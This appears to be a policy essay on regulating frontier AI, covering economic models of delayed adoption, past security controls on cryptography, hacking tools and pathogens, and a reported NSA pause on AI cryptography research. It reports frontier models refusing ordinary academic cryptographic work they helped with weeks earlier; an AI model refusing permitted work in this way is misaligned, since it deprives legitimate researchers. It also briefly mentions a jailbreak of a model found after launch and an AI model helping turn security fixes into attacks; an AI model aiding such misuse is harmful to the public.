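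Researchers will also struggle to measure the effects of frontier AI law directly. Difference-in-differences works well with thousands of start-ups in each group, but there are only a dozen frontier developers, and most of them sell worldwide. That leaves no good comparison group, and one company's bad year could look like the effect of a law.

### When slower is better

Economists have also asked whether slowing a technology down, treated so far as a drawback, could be the right choice. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

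In the model, society doesn't know at first whether the technology is harmful. Each year without a disaster makes harm look less likely, so waiting provides information. A sector should switch when the gain from doing so now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck, which is the product of four things:

- the chance that the technology is harmful
- the yearly rate at which the harm would then appear
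- the chance that the sector can't switch back
- the value of everything the sector would lose by being stuck, now and in future

This example uses invented numbers. A sector's output starts at 100 a year with the old technology and grows by 1% a year. With the new technology, it starts at 150 and grows by 2%. The new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, the harm appears at a rate of 10% a year, and a sector then has a 50% chance of being stuck with the technology. The harm starts at 165 a year in a low-damage sector and 300 in a high-damage one, and grows with the technology. Future amounts are discounted at 5% a year.

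| | Low-damage sector | High-damage sector |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from switching now | 50 | 50 |
| Expected loss at first | 30, so switch | 75, so wait |
| Expected loss once the chance of harm is 10% | 15, so switch | 37.5, so switch |
| The same, if the new technology grows by 4% a year | 20, so switch | 87.5, so wait |

So the best policy is to start with the safer uses and add the riskier ones as confidence grows. In this example, the chance of harm would fall from 20% to 10% after about eight years without a disaster.

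The last row shows the model's most surprising result. A technology that improves faster can deserve slower adoption, because its capacity for harm grows with its abilities. A short delay also sacrifices only a small part of the much larger benefits to come. (The table holds the technologies at today's quality. In the full model, faster growth can speed up adoption at first by widening the new technology's lead.)

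Unregulated companies will adopt a new technology too fast if other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If governments can't set such taxes, they can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. An AI filter that blocks virology requests but allows accountancy ones follows a similar logic.

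The result depends on several assumptions. If the technology proves harmful, the damage must outweigh the benefits, and some adoption must be irreversible. The model also has a single planner, so no rival country goes ahead while this one waits. The most important assumption is that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms only by using a technology, so delay teaches them nothing. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 3 each time. Using it loses 0.2 per period on average, so a cautious planner would never start.

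But if full use in the first period reveals the truth, the planner can stop after bad news and continue after good news. There is a 60% chance of gaining 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.54 today if the planner values next period's results at 90% of this period's. Subtracting the first period's expected loss of 0.2 leaves an expected gain of 0.34 from starting at once. If the planner can't stop, the expected loss is 0.38. Gans finds that a limited rollout can be the best choice in that case, because it reveals something about the danger without committing everyone.

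Gans also warns that the prospect of regulation alone can reduce innovation. He cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible.

Frontier AI fits both models in part. AISI measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability without a public release, as Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption requires. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 came to light only after launch, which supports Gans. Testers can learn much in a laboratory about what a model can do, but less about how millions of people will try to misuse it.

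In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a rule that uses both kinds of learning. They argue that taxes alone don't work, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't see what each of them believes. Under their rule, the regulator first decides whether a model can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial. After a trial, it uses the results to approve or withdraw the model.

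Such a trial could work for a closed model, which its developer can offer to a few hundred vetted users and then shut off. It would not work if the trial meant publishing the model's weights, because the regulator couldn't get them back.

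## What did earlier security controls do to research?

Governments have often tried to keep dangerous knowledge or materials from enemies without stopping legitimate research. Those attempts resemble frontier AI regulation more closely than privacy or labour law does. The most relevant rules covered cryptography, hacking tools, computer break-ins, reports of software flaws, and deadly pathogens. Most were broader than their purpose required. Officials usually narrowed them after researchers complained, but took between four and 36 years to do so. There is a good statistical study only of the pathogen rules. The evidence on the others consists mostly of lawsuits, cancelled talks and surveys.

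### When encryption counted as a weapon

American law long treated encryption as a weapon. Exporting it, or technical data about it, required a licence, because the government wanted to keep reading foreign messages. This hardly affected universities until the mid-1970s, when academics began inventing strong encryption methods of their own. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, which still protects much of the internet.

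In July 1977, a letter writer warned a large engineering society that professors about to present papers on encryption might be breaking arms-trafficking law. The writer worked for the NSA, according to Rachelandthecity (2026), in *Thomas Massie Fought the NSA*, a personal newsletter. The agency said the employee had acted alone, and a Senate committee agreed. The MIT team stopped mailing out copies of its paper for some months while lawyers looked into it, then published in February 1978.

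The NSA asked Congress for a law limiting what cryptography researchers could publish. When Congress refused, the agency set up a voluntary system in which academics could send it their papers before publication. This seems to have done little damage to the field, which started its own annual conference in 1981 and grew quickly. But companies with government business were less free to ignore the NSA than professors were. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the agency objected, and the paper came out only because an activist posted a copy online.

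The export rules had a larger effect on software. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export encryption only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, so a computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. With a 128-bit key, the same computer would need about 10^22 years. Companies such as Netscape therefore sold versions of their software abroad with weaker encryption than the versions they sold at home.

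Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had written, but officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that the Constitution protects source code as speech. In January 2000 the government dropped most of its encryption controls. Companies could export strong mass-market encryption after a single review, and anyone could publish source code online if they notified officials.

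Many web servers kept supporting the weak keys for old customers after the controls ended, which made ordinary people's connections less secure. Fifteen years later, in 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick a modern browser and server into using those keys. One such attack, Logjam, worked against about 8% of the million most popular websites.

### The dispute of December 2026

AI companies published their first cryptographic discoveries openly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Mythos Preview in July. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better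 time" for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was just choosing replacements for its old ones. The new codes, called post-quantum cryptography, are meant to survive attacks by future quantum computers.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and had promptly told the US government. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards.

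Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. The NSA was reportedly also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial users could do. It was unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

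*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported the request but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA answered on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). But the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow their research (*NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, DiMolfetta, 2026).

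There is a serious argument for the NSA's caution. A software company can often patch a bug in days, but replacing a broken encryption method means changing millions of devices and can take years. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how this research is done and who sees the results.

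Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, accepts part of this argument. She supports holding back a dangerous discovery while people assess it and prepare defences (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she objects to slowing the research itself, because cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and because mathematical discoveries may not stay inside one country. Writing for a technology policy think tank, Castro also warns that restricting researchers could leave Americans more exposed (Castro, 2026, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*).

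One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead. This probably overstates the loss, because the 90 days refer to general ability and Chinese models are further behind in hacking. Neither gap measures skill at breaking ciphers. An indefinite pause would still eventually use up any lead.

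Secrecy about the findings has also left defenders unsure which algorithms are weak. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, named no affected algorithms in its only statement. One respected engineer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem lies in widely used elliptic curves, and the security writer Bruce Schneier heard something similar from a source. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and break important systems. The harm is limited, though, because the official advice is to move to post-quantum methods, whichever of the old ones is weak. A hospital can follow that advice without the details, but it can't tell which systems to change first.

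Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that frontier models now refuse to help academic colleagues with ordinary cryptographic research that they would have helped with weeks earlier. Anthropic has since banned the use of Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, even by customers it has vetted for cyber work. Users may still use Claude to add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptographic code. The company admits that its filter may also block the design of new cryptography and some number theory.

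Anthropic expects its ban to affect fewer than six in 100,000 sessions on its Opus models. But few people do research in cryptography, so those sessions could still be a large share of their work. Grubbs expects companies like Google to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and independent researchers go without, and fears that the NSA will end up controlling a field it failed to control in the 1970s. Grubbs made this forecast within days of the change and has no data yet on lost research. It is also unclear whether the NSA asked for the ban or Anthropic chose it.

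### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

In 2013 the 41 countries then in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added controls related to "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies such as Italy's Hacking Team from selling spyware to repressive governments. The text controlled the systems used to create and operate spyware and the technology for developing it. It didn't control the spyware itself, because doing so might have made the victims into exporters.

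Security researchers develop much the same technology, because their reports often include a working exploit. Published information was exempt from the controls, but a private report to a foreign company did not count as published. A researcher in Texas might therefore have needed a licence to warn a German software maker privately, but could have posted the same exploit publicly without one, even though criminals could read it there. A team responding to an attack in several countries would have had a similar problem, with less time to apply for a licence.

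The controls had a visible but small effect on research, partly because the United States never put the original version into force. The Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015 but dropped it after receiving more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Japan did apply the controls, and HP withdrew as sponsor of a hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because of the legal complications. Nobody seems to have counted the reports that researchers withheld as a result of the controls.

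American officials went back to the other members to renegotiate the controls, with a delegation that included security experts such as Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5 in 2026. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. The exemptions apply to anyone doing this work, whether they are an independent bug hunter or a Microsoft employee. The United States brought the revised controls into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

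The rule also had some success against its intended targets. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, though the company could still apply to sell to individual countries.

### Laws against break-ins and copying

Two American laws caused researchers trouble for much longer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who access a computer "without authorization", a phrase it doesn't define. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, and almost all software is copyrighted. Congress was targeting hackers and pirates, but a researcher who takes apart the software in a heart pump may also have to break a digital lock.

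Companies used both laws to stop researchers from disclosing flaws. In 2001 the music industry threatened the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten over a paper on defeating its copy protection. He withdrew the paper from one conference and presented it at another four months later. In 2008 a judge barred three MIT students from describing flaws in Boston's subway tickets at a hacking conference. The order lapsed after ten days, when the conference was already over, but the organisers had already given the slides to all attendees.

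These cases delayed research more than they stopped it. The fear of being sued probably did more harm. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration surveyed security researchers in 2016, 60% said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. The respondents volunteered, so they may have been more worried than most researchers, but even if the true share were much lower, many flaws would go unreported.

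Officials corrected the copyright law first because it lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years for activities that the ban on breaking digital locks would harm. The Librarian approved an exemption for good-faith security research in 2015 and widened it in 2018 to cover more kinds of device. The exemption still doesn't let researchers distribute the tools they use, and someone has to request its renewal each time.

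The computer-crime law has no such procedure. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed it, ruling that people allowed to use a database don't break the law by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department promised not to prosecute good-faith research. That promise doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it.

### China's 48-hour rule

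Since September 2021, companies that sell software or network equipment in China have had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers must consult the ministry before publishing an unpatched flaw, and may share unpublished details abroad only with the product's maker. The stated aim is to get flaws fixed quickly and prevent misuse, but the state also learns about flaws before anyone can install a patch. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might help the Chinese government stockpile vulnerabilities, and pointed to growing use of zero-days by Chinese state hackers, though that growth could have had other causes.

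The ministry soon showed Chinese companies that it took reporting seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4Shell vulnerability and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the affected software, which is good practice almost everywhere. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly told the government. The 48-hour duty arguably didn't apply, because Alibaba hadn't written the software.

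It is harder to say how much research the rule has prevented. Chinese teams had stopped attending foreign hacking contests in 2018, so the 2021 rule can't be the only cause of a later fall in sharing. Mosk's data start in 2024, so they can't show what changed from earlier years. But they do show that some information about Chinese products is still published despite the rule. Researchers outside China can publish a flaw in a product such as a Huawei router through an independent body, without Huawei's help. After April 2026, Chinese firms published more of their own vulnerabilities, and more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in those firms' products.

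Beijing doesn't appear to have loosened the rule, and Chinese researchers have no public procedure like the American copyright one for requesting an exemption.

### Anthrax, Ebola and the cost of a paper

American controls on pathogens began in 1996, when Congress was worried about how easily people could obtain dangerous germs. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* explains that the first law created a list of "select agents" and regulated their transfer between laboratories. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, Congress restricted who could access the listed agents, and a 2002 law required even laboratories that only possessed them to register. Their staff had to pass a background check.

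According to *Pathogen Security*, the scientists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that these rules might hinder work on vaccines and treatments and so leave society more vulnerable.

Dias and colleagues (2010) tested whether two US security laws had harmed research in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*. They counted papers, authors and collaborations on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that isn't on the select agent list, as a control. After 2002, more people published more papers on anthrax and Ebola, and the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. American collaboration with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but fell for anthrax research that didn't need live, virulent bacteria. Authors also left the field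 faster than before, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella*.

The largest change was that each paper on a listed pathogen took roughly two to five times as much federal research money as before. This was not visible in the total number of papers because the government was spending much more on biodefence. If funding rises fivefold and each paper costs three times as much, the number of papers still grows by two thirds.

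The controls probably don't account for the whole increase. A sudden rise in funding pays for buildings and inexperienced teams before it produces papers, and some of it goes to projects that weren't good enough to get funding earlier. The government also added costs beyond what the law required. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes that agencies working with these pathogens, including the Defense Department, imposed stricter security programmes of their own.

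Later changes made the rules fit the danger better. In 2012 officials put the most dangerous agents in a top tier with extra security and removed some others from the list. The law also requires them to review the list at least every two years. The rules can still miss a threat while burdening ordinary research. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal review, the programme covers synthetic genetic material only if it is a whole viral genome, which leaves out shorter dangerous sequences.

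In October 2014 the American government imposed a pause much like the one the NSA reportedly requested. It stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, but officials then let 10 of them resume, some because they were needed to develop vaccines or treatments. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review of the riskiest projects.

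### What made some controls easier to live with

| Control | Clearest harm to research | First major correction | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption controls, from 1977 | Delayed papers; a licence needed to publish a cipher | Most export controls dropped, 2000 | About 22 |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 1986 | Talks blocked; flaws probably unreported | Supreme Court ruling, 2021; prosecutors' promise, 2022 | 35 to 36 |
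| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, 1998 | Papers withdrawn under threat | Exemption for security research, 2015 | 17 |
| US pathogen law, 2002 | Two to five times the cost per paper | Stricter and looser tiers, 2012 | 10 |
| Wassenaar intrusion controls, 2013 | A contest lost its sponsor | Exemptions for disclosure and incident response, 2017 | 4 |
| China's reporting rule, 2021 | Less freedom to share flaws abroad | None apparent | – |

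The pathogen rules were expensive, but scientists could work under them. A laboratory could look up whether its bacterium was on the list, register, and carry on. The computer-crime law required no fees or paperwork from careful researchers, but nobody could be sure what it allowed. Congress also paid the costs of the pathogen rules, which limited the damage to research. Without the extra biodefence money, the rules could have cut the number of anthrax papers by half or more.

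The scope of a control mattered at least as much as its clarity. The pathogen law mainly governed possession of particular germs, and scientists could still publish and discuss their results. The encryption and Wassenaar controls covered the explanations that researchers send each other, which are much harder than germs to sort into safe and dangerous. Wassenaar eventually exempted an activity, which helped small researchers more than exempting approved institutions would have.

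Wassenaar was corrected fastest because officials published a draft and asked for comments before it could do much harm in the United States. Critics could point to the exact words that would stop them from warning a software maker about a flaw. The reported NSA pause has no public text, no end date and nobody to appeal to, so a cryptographer who thinks it is too broad can't say which words to change. Anthropic's ban is easier to contest because the company has published what it forbids.

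The table may make the controls look worse than they were, since their successes are mostly hidden. If weak exported encryption let the NSA read a hostile government's messages for ten years, the public wouldn't know. Nobody can count the terrorists who failed to obtain anthrax because of a background check. The record shows that officials could often have got the same protection with narrower rules, but it can't establish that having no rules would have been better.

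### Controlling a tool instead of a paper

Most of the earlier controls were easy to evade. In the 1990s, MIT Press printed the source code of PGP, a strong encryption program, as a book because the export rules didn't cover books. People abroad bought copies and scanned them. A cryptographer who loses access to a closed model has no similar workaround, and the weaker open-weight models may not be able to do the same work. Limits on closed models can therefore hinder honest researchers more than the old encryption rules did.

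AI filters also work without courts or prosecutors. Felten could sue, and Bernstein won, because someone had threatened to punish them for publishing. When Claude refuses a request, nobody is punished, and a private company is generally free to decide what its product will do. If officials privately ask for the refusal, a researcher may never find out whom to sue. But a developer can correct a filter in weeks if it wants to, as Anthropic did for much of biology in August. None of the laws in the table changed nearly as fast.

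The pathogen rules suggest that registration can work, but they depend on physical samples that an inspector can find in a freezer. A developer can register the users of a closed model in much the same way. Open-weight models are more like the PGP book, since anyone can copy them.

Publishing may also be more dangerous now than it was in these earlier cases. In 1978 very few people could have turned a paper about a weak cipher into an attack. An AI model can now do some of that work for anyone, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's security fixes. That strengthens the case for delaying publication of a dangerous method until defenders have time to prepare, which Goldwasser also supports. It is a weaker reason to stop looking for weaknesses, because foreign researchers with similar models can find them too.
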